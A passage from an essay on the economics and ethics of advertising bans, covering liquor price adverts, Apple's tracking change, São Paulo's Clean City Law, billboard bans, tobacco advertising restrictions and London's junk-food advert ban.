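Prices in Rhode Island fell by less than 1 per cent relative to Massachusetts, which could easily have been chance. Shops cut the prices of the drinks they advertised by more than 20 per cent, although this figure comes from only 22 recorded prices. Other prices stayed the same. The owner of one small shop had promised to match any cut by a large rival nearby, but on average the shops that did not advertise did not match their rivals' cuts.

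Customers could still have saved money by changing shops. The shops that advertised in the newspaper after the ban ended had already been about 8 per cent cheaper than the others during it, and they seem to have gained customers afterwards. Milyo and Waldfogel had no sales figures, so they estimated the shift from sales of lottery tickets, which nearly all the shops stocked. The advertisers' share of ticket sales rose from 16.4 to 18.4 per cent. If two customers in a hundred moved to shops that were 8 per cent cheaper, the average bill fell by less than 0.2 per cent, before counting the discounts on advertised drinks.

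These results conflict with Benham's less than they seem to. Rhode Island had banned only price adverts. In five states that banned only price adverts for glasses, Benham found that glasses cost just $1.32 more than in states with no restrictions, though this result depended heavily on New York. Rhode Island also forbade anyone to own more than one liquor shop, so a cheap chain could not move in as the opticians' chains had done. The study followed prices for only a year, which may be too short a time for expensive shops to go out of business.

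A ban on all paid advertising would be closer to the complete bans on advertising glasses than to Rhode Island's law. It would be most likely to raise prices where a large, low-price seller needs adverts to attract enough customers. A government could limit these price increases by publishing prices itself. Milyo and Waldfogel describe an earlier Canadian experiment in which a public board collected and publicised grocery prices in one market. Average prices there fell compared with a market where it did not. The board used newspaper adverts as well as direct mail, so a ban would need an exception for such public notices.

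### Advertising as a sign of quality

Shoppers can't tell from a list of prices how good the products are. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) distinguishes qualities a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those she discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. A shop gains little by lying about a dress, because the buyer will see it before she pays. A tuna company can call its fish delicious whether or not it is, so a sensible buyer ignores the claim. Nelson argued that she can still learn something from the fact that the company advertises.

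Suppose two bakeries each make £1 profit on a loaf, and each has to spend £4 on adverts to win a new customer. New customers of the good bakery come back and buy ten loaves in all, while those of the bad bakery buy only one. The good bakery earns £10 from each new customer, or £6 after paying for the adverts, while the bad bakery earns £1 and so loses £3. Only the good bakery has a reason to advertise, so a shopper who chooses the advertised bread gets the better loaf.

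Schmalensee's objection about cheap, bad bread applies if the bad bakery makes £5 on each loaf. It then gains £1 from every customer it fools, so it will advertise too. The argument also fails if customers rarely come back, because the good bakery then earns no more from a new customer than the bad one does. This might be true of a restaurant beside a tourist attraction. And some buyers cannot judge a product even after using it. Someone who takes vitamin pills for a year may not know whether they worked.

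Firms also need to know whether their adverts make money, but Lewis and Rao found that this is often hard to measure. A bad bakery that doesn't realise its adverts lose money has no reason to stop buying them.

Nelson had little direct evidence that popular brands offer better value. In three issues of *Life* magazine from 1972, advertisers described six brands as the largest in their category and none as lower-ranked. This suggests that advertisers expect size to impress buyers, but it doesn't show that larger brands offer better value.

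Nelson was not troubled by people who simply believe a celebrity's paid endorsement, because he thought they buy what careful reasoning would have led them to buy. This is a reasonable answer to someone worried about bad purchases, but it doesn't address Crisp's objection about autonomy, which applies even to good purchases.

A bakery could also show confidence in its bread without paid advertising by giving away a thousand buns, since it will recover the cost only if people like them enough to return. But the giveaway would reach only people who pass the shop, while an advert can reach the whole town.

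### New and small firms

Firms that nobody has heard of have the greatest need for a way to reach a wide audience. Some evidence on how they might fare under restrictions comes from April 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*, 80 to 85 per cent of users refused. The change made it harder for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to learn who had bought a product after seeing an advert and to find others like them, although Apple did not ban any adverts.

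In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured what this information is worth in an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta aimed most of each campaign at people who seemed likely to buy, using records of purchases on other sites and apps. It aimed a small part at people who seemed likely to click, which it can predict from its own data. In both parts, it withheld the adverts from some people at random so the researchers could count the extra customers the adverts brought in.

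At the median, an extra customer cost $38.16 with the purchase records and $49.93 without them, a rise of 31 per cent. An advertiser spending $1,259 a week, the median in the study, would therefore gain 25 extra customers without the records instead of 33. The table separates advertisers who had recently spent less than the median on Meta's adverts from those who had spent more.

| Median results | Small advertisers | Large advertisers |
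|---|---|---|
| Extra customers per $1,000, with purchase records | 80.9 | 13.5 |
| Customers lost per $1,000, without them | 17.6 | 3.8 |
| Cost of an extra customer, with purchase records | $12.37 | $74.06 |
| Cost of an extra customer, without them | $15.82 | $103.03 |

Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers more, because they lose more customers for each $1,000 they spend. But small advertisers' costs rise by only 28 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for large ones. The first row of the table, which is the most relevant to a total ban, suggests that a small advertiser would lose about 81 customers for every $1,000 it had been spending, while a large one would lose about 14.

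Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. The experiment simulated what would happen if a single advertiser lost the data. If all advertisers lost it at once, they might bid less for adverts, and prices might fall. The experiment also cannot show whether a small firm's extra customers would otherwise have bought from another small firm.

Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of Apple's change itself in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*. The proportion of people who clicked on the most affected Meta adverts fell by 37 per cent. Online shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8 and 40 per cent of their revenue relative to shops that had relied on it less, and smaller shops bore most of the loss. Small shops had been getting about 60 per cent of their traffic from Meta, compared with 30 per cent for large ones, according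 to UCLA Anderson Review's summary. One of the researchers, Daniel McCarthy, told Smith Brain Trust (2024) that the small shops could not make up the loss by advertising elsewhere. But some of their sales may have gone to competitors, so the loss to all shops together was probably smaller.

Customers seem to have lost as well. In *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2024) found that greater exposure to Apple's change led to fewer business establishments and higher prices. The result resembles Benham's finding about glasses. However, Meta supplied the advertising data for this study too.

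A more encouraging study, *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023; revised June 2026), followed apps on Apple's and Google's stores for 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but the number of apps soon recovered. Users' reviews showed no meaningful change in how much people used the apps or how good they found them. New apps did better than established ones.

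App counts and reviews are poor measures of revenue, so developers may have earned less and carried on. Apps also differ from online shops because people who want an app search the app store, where new apps are listed. A new shop selling dog toys on its own website has no equivalent place where customers are sure to look. A ban would do less harm to newcomers in markets that have such a place.

A ban on only some advertising could also hurt small firms by raising the price of the advertising that is still allowed. Researchers at Columbia Business School, who studied TikTok's 14-hour shutdown in the United States in January 2025, argue that banning the app there would raise the price of adverts on Facebook and Instagram because TikTok's advertisers would move to them. The same could happen if a government banned adverts in chatbots but not on social media, and firms with the smallest budgets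 would find the higher prices hardest to pay.

### Who would pay for free services

Advertising is the main source of revenue for many online services (Miller, 2023, *Privacy Policy and the Future of the Online Economy*). How much of it they lose depends on the type of restriction. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) estimates that publishers in the EU lose 18.3 per cent of this revenue on average when they cannot track a user, or 23.3 per cent in a second study. A ban on targeted advertising might therefore leave a news site with about four fifths of its advertising income, while a ban on all paid advertising would leave it with none.

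Suppose a news site has a million readers and earns 50p a month from showing adverts to each of them. After a total ban it charges £5 a month. If one reader in ten subscribes, the site replaces the £500,000 a month it has lost. The other 900,000 lose access, even though letting them read the site would cost almost nothing. Poorer readers are likely to be over-represented among them. The site could keep some articles free, or charge students and pensioners less, but it would need more from everyone else.

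Readers already pay for advertising indirectly, because advertisers have to cover its cost from what they sell. Advertisers spent $700 billion worldwide in 2021, or roughly $90 per person. A ban would at first leave this money with the advertisers. Shoppers would benefit only if competition forced prices down, and even then the savings would not automatically reach the newspapers and websites that had lost their advertising income.

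Governments could make up some of the difference with public money. A flat fee for every household, like the licence fee that funds the BBC, takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. An income tax avoids this problem, but either arrangement gives politicians a way to punish news organisations that criticise them. Giving every adult a voucher to spend on any news service would weaken politicians' control over who receives the money, though they would still decide how much there was and which services counted as news.

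Search engines and AI chatbots would also have to charge users or find another source of money. Chatbots have an extra difficulty because every answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. A company could use subscription revenue to fund a limited free version, but students or jobseekers who could not afford a subscription would then get fewer or worse answers.

Adverts can also be unfair to poorer users. If a company shows them only to people who do not subscribe, richer users can pay for unsponsored advice, while poorer users get advice that a sponsor may have influenced. Banning promotion within answers would protect poorer users from this, and the company could still earn money from adverts shown separately from the answers.

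### The freedom to sell and to be solicited

Some people would object to a ban even if it raised no prices, harmed no small firms and left every free service running, because it would stop adults from dealing with each other as they wish. On this view, a baker who may sell bread may also look for buyers and pay someone to help her find them, just as she pays someone to bake, and her customers are entitled to hear the offer and turn it down.

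Some old advertising laws show what these critics fear. In 1963 Arkansas outlawed "baiting, persuading, or enticing the public into buying" glasses, according to Benham. Florida listed adverts for free eye tests as conduct likely to deceive or defraud the public. In Rhode Island, Milyo and Waldfogel report, the state cited the liquor retailer John Haronian for an advert that gave the prices of peanuts and crisps, showed pictures of liquor, and included the word "wow". Haronian's competitors had urged the state to act, and it decided that the advert illegally hinted at liquor prices. In both trades, established sellers were asking the state to protect them from cheaper ones. Rhode Island's association of liquor shops also supported the ban on price adverts, and many optometrists supported the bans on advertising glasses.

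A ban on paid advertising would also restrict some sellers much more than others. A supermarket chain with 500 branches could still advertise itself through its shopfronts, and a film star who opened a bakery could praise its bread to her followers for free. A baker with one shop in a side street has to reach people through someone else's audience, which usually costs money.

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. He was less certain about advisers who make a living by promoting something that society considers an evil. His doubt gives some support to a ban on cigarette adverts, but very little to a ban on adverts for bread.

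Supporters of a ban reply that nobody has unlimited freedom to trade. A baker has to keep her kitchen clean, weigh her loaves honestly and avoid misleading adverts, and few people think these rules are unfair to her. Even where the law recognises a right to conduct a business, it lets governments limit that right.

This reply shows that health and fairness can justify some limits on trade, but a total ban needs a further argument. A hygiene rule addresses a particular danger, and any baker who follows it can keep selling. A total ban would stop honest adverts along with dishonest ones. To defend it on the same grounds, supporters would have to identify a harm that nearly all paid advertising causes, or show that regulators cannot separate harmful adverts from the rest.

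The customer's freedom to hear offers is easier to reconcile with restrictions, because it includes the freedom not to hear them. Someone who opens a directory of local bakers has chosen to see offers, while someone waiting at a bus stop opposite a billboard has not and cannot easily avoid looking at it. A law could allow paid listings that people choose to consult and ban adverts that interrupt them. Shoppers would keep much of the price information that Stigler thought valuable, but a newcomer would still struggle to sell something that nobody yet knows to look for.

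## What happened in places that banned outdoor advertising?

São Paulo, a city of about 11 million people, removed nearly all advertising from its streets in 2007. Four American states have banned billboards, and the French city of Grenoble has removed hundreds of advertising signs from its streets. São Paulo's ban quickly changed how the city looked, and most residents approved. There is much less evidence on how these bans affect sales, prices or the total amount of advertising people see.

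### What São Paulo's law covered

São Paulo's mayor, Gilberto Kassab, signed the Clean City Law on 26 September 2006, after the council passed it by 45 votes to 1. Some accounts date the signing to December, when the city issued the detailed rules. The law took effect on 1 January 2007, and businesses had 90 days to comply, according to NYC Global Partners' *Best Practice* (2011), which relies on information from the city's own officials.

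Câmara Municipal de São Paulo's *Lei nº 14.223, de 26 de setembro de 2006* (2006) lets a business identify itself on its own premises, within limits, but forbids it to advertise on any other property, public or private. The rule resembles the payment test, because a bakery usually has to pay to use someone else's wall. But it would also forbid a poster that the baker's friend put up on his own house for free.

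Under the law, a bakery with a shopfront eight metres wide may have one sign of up to 1.5 square metres. If the front is between 10 and 100 metres wide, the sign may be up to 4 square metres, and only wider properties may have two signs. The bakery may not hang out a banner advertising cheap rolls, and the law also covers posters inside the shop that are within a metre of the window. The ban applies to advertising on cars, buses and bicycles, but not on lorries carrying goods. NYC Global Partners lists flyers among the banned items, although the law does not mention them.

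The council left bus shelters, public clocks and other street furniture to a later law. It also let a city commission set the rules for new technologies and unusual projects, and advertisers later took advantage of both provisions.

The basic fine was 10,000 reais per advert, plus 1,000 reais for each square metre above four. The owner of a 24-square-metre billboard would pay 30,000 reais at first, then 60,000 every fifteen days until it came down. If a billboard stayed up after the deadline, the city could fine the landowner, the advertiser, and the companies that installed and maintained it, and none of them could avoid the fine by blaming another.

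The city chose a ban partly because it had failed to enforce milder rules. For *Primeiras aproximações críticas às políticas de controle de anúncios na paisagem urbana* (2013), Casarin and Gonçalves Santiago interviewed seven people from the city government, the advertising and retail trades, and other interested groups. Under the old rules, a company could display an advert while waiting for the city to answer its application. The city could not keep up with the applications, so billboard companies benefited from the delay. They also had allies on the council, which had passed lenient laws. With a ban, officials no longer had to judge thousands of billboards one at a time.

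### Opposition and removal

Dalton Silvano, an advertising executive, cast the only vote against the law and warned that the city would be lonelier without adverts, according to Emerging Europe's *Out of sight*. Clear Channel Outdoor, one of the world's largest billboard companies, sued on constitutional grounds and lost. Business groups predicted losses of $133 million and 20,000 jobs. Some opponents argued that the streets would be more dangerous without the light from billboards, according to the design podcast 99% Invisible.

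Most accounts say about 15,000 billboards came down in São Paulo. NYC Global Partners reports that 15,000 were standing before the law, but that the city removed only 1,500. The smaller figure may be a misprint or may leave out billboards that their owners took down. Shopkeepers also had to deal with about 300,000 signs that broke the new limits. Herro, in *Sao Paulo bans outdoor ads in fight against pollution*, reports more than $8 million in fines. Removal cost the city almost nothing because businesses had to pay for it.

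It is harder to say whether the predicted losses came true. Representatives of retailers and billboard companies told Casarin and Gonçalves Santiago that several firms had gone bankrupt, either because of fines or because the ban had ended their line of work. This is plausible, since a company that only rents out billboards would have nothing left to sell. But the claim comes from the side that lost, without a count of firms or jobs to compare with the forecast. The forecast was also a poor guide to the cost for the whole city, because a shop that stops renting a billboard can use the money for staff, lower prices or adverts elsewhere.

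### What the bare walls revealed

Several accounts of the aftermath repeat the observations of one reporter, Vinicius Galvão of the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. He told WNYC Studios that he used to find his way by a large Panasonic billboard and now used the art deco building it had covered. The removals also exposed shanty towns that many residents had not known about. People could see through the windows of small workshops that Bolivian migrants were sleeping where they worked. Galvão described the city's shock but did not say what anyone did for the migrants afterwards.

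Many of the newly visible buildings were in poor condition. Casarin and Gonçalves Santiago report that the city responded by waiving that year's property tax for owners who restored their façades. City workers also painted over murals, including a 680-metre work by the twin brothers Os Gêmeos in 2008. After a public outcry, the city changed its rules to protect street art.

Companies looked for ways to stay visible without signs. Galvão said Citibank was painting its building a strong blue so people could recognise it from far away. General Electric paid muralists to paint its logo onto three tower blocks. Marcello Serpa, of the advertising agency Almap BBDO, described this as a subtle way for the company to talk about its products. Converse sponsored street art based on pedestrians' shadows.

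The city tried to limit some of this. According to NYC Global Partners, officials count a company's brand colours and decorative figures outside the door towards the space a shop may use for its sign. Nobody has published a count of painted buildings or sponsored murals, so these cases may be rare. They do show a risk in banning only the most obvious adverts, because people know that someone paid for a billboard but may not realise this about a mural.

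### How adverts returned

In September 2011 São Paulo's city council voted to let outdoor advertising return at 43,000 sites, under rules the city would set when it invited companies to bid, according to ACIF's *Câmara de SP aprova projeto que prevê o retorno da atividade*. In October 2012 JCDecaux, the world's largest outdoor-advertising company, won a 25-year contract to run 1,000 digital clocks that carry adverts. At bus stops, a search engine ran an interactive advert that let people check the weather at their destination.

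São Paulo's government thus came to control the supply of street advertising, which it had earlier tried to end. It gained more say over where adverts appeared and how large they were, and a financial interest in those that remained, because an advert on a street clock is worth more on an otherwise bare avenue than among hundreds of billboards. A government in this position has reasons both to keep private billboards banned and to approve more sites of its own.

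Advertisers could also move to places that the law did not cover. Emerging Europe reports that most of the city's advertising spending moved indoors and online, and that the São Paulo firm Eletromidia now runs about 66,000 digital panels in shopping centres and metro stations. The move to indoor panels is to be expected, since people cannot see them from the street. It is less clear that the ban pushed money online, because online advertising has also grown in cities that kept their billboards. Much of the money would probably have moved anyway. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would have to compare São Paulo's spending with that of similar Brazilian cities before and after 2007.

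### Approval and sales

The best-documented result is that most residents liked the ban. In mid-2007 the polling institute Datafolha found 63 per cent in favour, according to Casarin and Gonçalves Santiago. The more famous figure is 70 per cent, but its date is uncertain. NYC Global Partners attributes it to a 2007 survey, while Emerging Europe dates it to 2011. GOOD's *A happy flourishing city with no advertising*, written about five years after the ban, also describes the survey as recent. There may have been two surveys with similar results, or later writers may have misdated a single survey.

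In a 2006 poll taken before the ban, only 5 per cent of residents named visual pollution as one of the city's pollution problems, but more than 80 per cent called it serious or very serious when asked how serious it was. Casarin and Gonçalves Santiago suggest that people in a crowded visual environment stop noticing most of it, and so don't think to complain. People may also call almost any problem serious once a pollster has named it. Either way, billboards do not seem to have been a pressing concern for most residents until politicians took up the issue.

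Approval of a ban does not show whether people bought less or bought different things. *The effect of an ad ban on retailer sales* (Gabel et al., 2024) examined this for print advertising, using a temporary ban that stopped all printed adverts by grocers in one German state during the COVID-19 pandemic. It compared a national grocer's sales there with its sales in an adjacent state, and found that the grocer's sales fell by 6 per cent in the state with the ban. However, households' purchase records showed no effect on the grocery market as a whole. The retailers that lost sales were those that offered and advertised weekly promotions.

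We would expect this from the example of the two bakeries if adverts mostly move customers from one shop to another. The result doesn't show that a billboard ban would leave total spending unchanged, because people have to buy food whether or not they see adverts for it. Adverts for perfume or holidays might create more new demand. Printed grocery adverts also tend to list the week's prices, while a typical billboard shows a brand and a picture. Shops might therefore lose fewer customers from a billboard ban, and shoppers would lose less information.

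### São Paulo's law in 2026

The main dispute is now over a plan for a small version of New York's Times Square. A company wants to put LED screens of 300 to 1,000 square metres on four buildings at a famous junction in the old centre. The Rio Times' *The Fight Over São Paulo’s “Times Square” Has Just Begun* reports that city officials said the screens would carry cultural and public content rather than commercial advertising. In March 2026 the city's landscape commission narrowly approved the plan. It allowed the screens to run only from 5 a.m. to 11 p.m. and limited sponsors' content to 30 per cent of what they show (Mengue, 2026, *Justiça nega recurso de Nunes e mantém suspensão da Times Square*).

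In return, the company would restore the façade of a historic church, a statue and an old clock. The city valued these and other benefits at 7.9 million reais. It relied on a clause in the 2006 law that lets companies pay for public improvements and put up a plaque acknowledging the agreement. The plaque's size must be proportional to the value of the work. Critics doubt that the company is giving enough and fear that other advertisers will use the same route.

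A court suspended the project on 27 May. An appeal court upheld the suspension on 21 September, according to *Justiça de SP mantém suspenso projeto da "Times Square paulistana"* (Macia, 2026). The judge who led the case, Fausto Seabra, noted that the commission had published its decision on 13 March, before the public consultation ended on 24 March. He also doubted whether the plan qualified as this kind of agreement, and pointed to possible costs for the city, such as inspecting the screens. The court has not yet decided whether the project is legal. The project's promoters were still talking to brands at the end of September, according to *Times Square de SP* (Sacchitiello, 2026).

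A bill before the council, *Projeto de Lei 01-00239/2023* (Nunes, 2023), would go much further. Councillor Rubinho Nunes (not the mayor, Ricardo Nunes) proposes to repeal the article that bans advertising away from a business's own premises. The bill would also raise the limit for a narrow shop's sign from 1.5 to 4 square metres and let adverts cover heritage buildings as long as 30 per cent of the building remained visible. São Paulo Secreto, a local guide, warns that billboards could then appear all over the city with no limit on their size. The council approved the bill in a first vote in 2025, but it needs a second vote to become law.

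Kassab told reporters in April 2026 that he might oppose the LED screens if they weakened his law (Correio da Manhã, 2026). *Após decreto no Rio, Nunes avisa que vai sancionar proibição de anúncios* (Nogueira, 2026) reports that in July the mayor promised to sign a new restriction, a ban on outdoor adverts for betting. The city would not have needed this separate ban if it had kept its streets free of advertising.

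### Four American states and Grenoble

Hawaii banned billboards in 1927, Vermont in 1968 and Maine in 1977, and Alaskan voters approved a ban in 1998. All four states let a business keep a sign on its own premises, a rule similar to São Paulo's. In a rural state, however, drivers may never pass the premises, so a motel two miles from the main road depends on some kind of sign at the turnoff.

Vermont and Maine solved this by putting up small, standard signs that show a business's name and the direction to it. The business pays a fee, so the sign is paid advertising under the payment test, and a total ban would need an exception for it. The signs keep much of what the informative view values in advertising, because they help drivers find a place to sleep. They also prevent rivals from spending more and more to outdo each other, because a hotel chain cannot buy a bigger sign than a family guesthouse.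 But like paid listings, the signs do less for a business that people aren't already looking for, such as a cheese factory that welcomes visitors.

Supporters often claim that these bans help tourism. All four states do attract many visitors, but people would travel to see their mountains, forests or beaches anyway. States with attractive scenery also have more reason to ban billboards, so comparing their tourism with that of other states would exaggerate the benefit. A better test would compare spending at roadside businesses just inside a state's border with spending just outside it, before and after the ban.

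In 2014 Grenoble's Green mayor, Éric Piolle, refused to renew the city's advertising contract with JCDecaux. By the middle of 2015 workers had taken down 326 hoardings, including 64 large billboards, and replaced many with trees, according to Emerging Europe. Piolle did not need a new law because the city controlled the advertising space and could decline to rent it out. This method cannot remove adverts from private walls. Laurence Ruffin, who succeeded Piolle in 2026, has turned to shop signs, which a city can restrict only by regulating other people's property.

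The number of hoardings shows that Piolle kept his promise, but it doesn't show whether residents were happier or local shops sold less. Other cities have kept their hoardings but restricted what may appear on them. Amsterdam, for example, has restricted adverts for flights and petrol cars.

### From streets to screens

Bans on outdoor advertising are unusually easy to enforce. An inspector, neighbour or competitor can spot an illegal billboard from the street. São Paulo's law requires each shop sign to display its licence number where passers-by can read it. A city can also identify the owner of the land a billboard stands on and fine them until the billboard comes down.

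Much persuasive technology has none of these features. Two people sitting together may see different targeted adverts on their phones. If an inspector asks a chatbot to recommend a bakery, other users may get a different answer, and the inspector cannot tell from the answer whether the bakery paid. To enforce a ban, a regulator would need to see the company's contracts and records as well as its product.

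A ban on outdoor advertising could increase people's exposure to targeted advertising. If a bakery moves its budget from a billboard to social media, people who used to pass the billboard get a clearer view of the street, but they may see more adverts chosen using data about them. São Paulo's experience shows that a ban limited to the street cannot prevent this shift, but not how often it happens.

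A government could apply the same idea to AI by treating a chatbot conversation as a kind of place and banning paid messages there, whatever they promote. Adverts separated from the answer would be fairly simple to ban because, like billboards, they have visible edges. Promotion within the answer is more like Citibank's blue building, because the advert is part of the thing people came to use. But a paid recommendation from a chatbot may look exactly like an honest one, whereas anyone in São Paulo could see that the building was blue, and an inspector who knew the bank's colours could work out why.

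## Do bans on advertising tobacco, food, alcohol or gambling reduce their use?

São Paulo removed street adverts for all products, but supporters of a ban on advertising one product, such as cigarettes, usually want people to buy less of it. Comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising have probably cut smoking by several per cent, although some researchers find no effect. Bans covering only one or two media seem to have had little effect. The evidence on food is mixed, and there is very little on alcohol or gambling.

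Governments that ban adverts for a product often tax it or require warnings on it at around the same time, and they tend to act after the public has started to turn against it. A study therefore needs to separate the effect of the ban from the effects of other changes.

### The American broadcast ban of 1971

American television and radio stopped carrying cigarette commercials on 2 January 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, and at first cigarette sales rose. John Maxwell, a tobacco analyst quoted in a history at the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, reported a rise of 2.3 per cent in 1971. He said this was partly because there were more people aged 20 to 40, who smoked the most.

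A specialist at the bank Manufacturers Hanover Trust thought the ban had contributed to the rise in smoking that followed it. *Deconstructing Cigarette Ads in a Counter Advertising Workshop* (2004) reports that from 1967 the Fairness Doctrine, which made broadcasters air both sides of controversial issues, required stations to run one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. When the ban ended the commercials, it also ended this requirement, and the messages became rare. Adults had smoked fewer cigarettes on average while the messages were frequent, but the average rose for three years afterwards.

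The timing fits the bank's explanation but can't prove it. The commercials and the messages disappeared together, so national sales figures show only the combined effect of losing both. The ban might have reduced smoking if the messages had stayed on air.

The tobacco companies benefited from the change. Their marketing spending fell from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Since sales did not fall, much of the savings probably became profit, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The companies had opposed the ban at first, but cooperated once they saw that it would free money for other advertising and rid them of the anti-smoking messages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later presented the episode as an example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

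Congress had expected some of the money to move to newspapers and magazines. A Senate committee proposed to stop the Commission from acting on print adverts until the middle of 1972. According to another history at the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an amendment on the Senate floor let the Commission require health warnings in adverts from July 1971, or act sooner if companies switched to print so heavily that it amounted to "gross abuse". *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) confirms that spending moved to print. It also finds that advertising had no significant effect on the total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but had stimulated competition between companies before 1971. If that is right, the commercials had mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, and banning them did more to protect the leading brands from competition than to protect people's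 health.

### Comprehensive and partial tobacco bans

Later researchers studied a range of bans by comparing many countries over many years. Saffer and Chaloupka, in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated that a comprehensive set of bans can reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3 per cent. They thought the ban on outdoor tobacco adverts in the American states' settlement with the industry would not change total advertising or smoking very much. The settlement also set aside $1.5 billion over five years for public education about tobacco, which they estimated could cut tobacco use by about 2 per cent. On these figures, the anti-smoking messages that Americans lost in 1971 may have reduced smoking more than the partial ban that replaced them.

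*The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption* added 30 developing countries and found that bans reduced consumption there too. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026) cites a study of 66 countries in which comprehensive bans lowered consumption by 11.7 per cent and partial bans had no significant effect. The campaign wants comprehensive bans, so it has a reason to pick the larger estimates. A newer systematic review, reported by ZME Science, found that bans particularly reduce the risk of people taking up smoking. This is plausible, since people who already smoke heavily don't need advertising to remind them to smoke.

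Some studies find no effect. *Youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* lists four earlier comparisons of adult smoking in rich countries, two of which found modest effects from comprehensive bans and two of which found none. In a review of 24 studies of smoking over time, most of which looked at total consumption in one or more countries, 18 pointed towards a reduction, but only ten of those were statistically significant.

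The disagreement is hard to settle because governments don't choose their advertising laws at random. Researchers can allow for cigarette prices and incomes, which statisticians record every year, but public attitudes are much harder to allow for. A country where smoking is becoming unpopular may pass a comprehensive ban, but its people would have smoked less anyway. It may also restrict smoking in bars and require larger warnings on packets. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that, in a comparison of 102 countries, consumption fell by about 8 per cent in those with complete bans and 1 per cent in those without. That gap includes the effects of those governments' other measures. The 6.3 per cent estimate is more careful, but part of it may also be due to such measures.

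Governments have largely accepted the case for comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising. Article 13 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires each country that joins to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, unless its constitution prevents this (WHO, 2017). But many countries still allow some forms of promotion.

### Why partial bans achieve less

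A company that can't advertise in one medium can spend the money in another. An invented example shows why closing the last medium may matter far more than closing the first. Suppose a cigarette company spends £100 million a year and divides it equally among whichever media are legal. In each medium, the first adverts reach the easiest customers, so spending four times as much wins only twice as many. If £25 million in one medium wins 5,000 customers, the company's results look like this:

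| Media still open | Spending on each | Customers won in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | £25 million | 20,000 |
| 3 | £33 million | 17,300 |
| 2 | £50 million | 14,100 |
| 1 | £100 million | 10,000 |
| 0 | nothing | 0 |

The company loses 2,700 customers when ads are banned in the first of the four media, and 10,000 when they are banned in the last. A researcher might easily miss the first effect in national sales figures. In practice the company would probably trim its budget as returns fell, so a partial ban would reduce smoking somewhat more than the table suggests. It would reduce smoking less if some of the 20,000 customers already smoked another brand.

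Companies can also move their money out of advertising altogether. According to the Federal Trade Commission, adverts made up 82 per cent of American tobacco companies' marketing spending in 1970, 67 per cent in 1980 and 21 per cent in 1990. Promotions such as discounts and payments to shops accounted for the rest. Most of the shift came more than ten years after the broadcast ban, so the ban can't fully explain it. But promotions gave companies another way to spend the money, and a discount may do more harm than a commercial, because cheaper cigarettes encourage people to smoke more. A government that bans adverts can raise tobacco tax to offset the discounts.

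Companies can also turn to sponsorship. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* describes how tobacco companies have funded Formula 1 racing and school building in China, and how manufacturers pay shopkeepers to let them control where cigarettes sit on the shelf. Companies can also promote related products. Britain has long banned most tobacco advertising, and tobacco companies are spending more on marketing other nicotine products there before restrictions on those begin in June 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Nicotine advertising expenditure rises ahead of ban* (2026).

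### Junk-food adverts on London's transport

In February 2019 Transport for London, which runs the city's Underground and buses, stopped carrying adverts for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. Its sites accounted for about 40 per cent of spending on outdoor advertising in London. It used a government points system to decide which products to exclude. Products gain points for calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and lose them for protein, fibre, and fruit and vegetables. Foods fail if they score four or more, and drinks fail if they score one or more.

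*Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared 977 households in London with 993 in the north of England, which had no such ban. Each household scanned the barcodes of the groceries it brought home. The records covered 36 weeks before the ban and 44 after it. The researchers estimated what Londoners would have bought without the ban by extending London's earlier trend and adding any changes they saw in the north.

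Compared with this estimate, London households bought 1,001 (6.7 per cent) fewer calories a week from the restricted kinds of food. That is about 385 calories per person, or 72 grams of milk chocolate. Purchases of chocolate and sweets were 19.4 per cent lower. The researchers found no significant change for sugary drinks, sugary cereals or savoury snacks.

Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, called the comparison a "ridiculous counterfactual" in which consumption would have risen sharply for no reason (IEA, *Validity of research on banning junk food advertising questioned*). He also pointed out that purchases had fallen in both places (FoodNavigator, *Junk food ad restrictions*, 2022).

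The unadjusted figures partly support his criticism. After the ban, the average London household bought 209 fewer calories a week from these foods than before, and the average northern household bought 79 fewer. The difference is 130 calories, or 0.9 per cent, far less than the estimated 1,001. Nearly all of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustments, including the assumption that London's earlier trend would have continued. If London's purchases had been rising by 22 calories a week relative to the north's before the ban, extending that trend would raise the estimate from 130 calories to 1,001. The researchers found no significant difference between the two regions' overall trends before the ban, but 36 weeks is a short time in which to detect such a small one.

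Other results support the researchers' conclusion. When they reran the analysis as if the ban had begun five months earlier, they found no effect, which suggests that the method doesn't find an effect every time it is used. The largest reduction was in chocolate and sweets, whose makers had no healthier version to advertise instead, whereas a drinks company could advertise its sugar-free cola.

A study of Bristol used almost the same method and got a very different result. The city's council stopped accepting junk-food adverts on its own sites in 2021. *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks* (Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues, 2026) compared 217 households in Bristol with 795 in other areas. The table compares the two cities' results.

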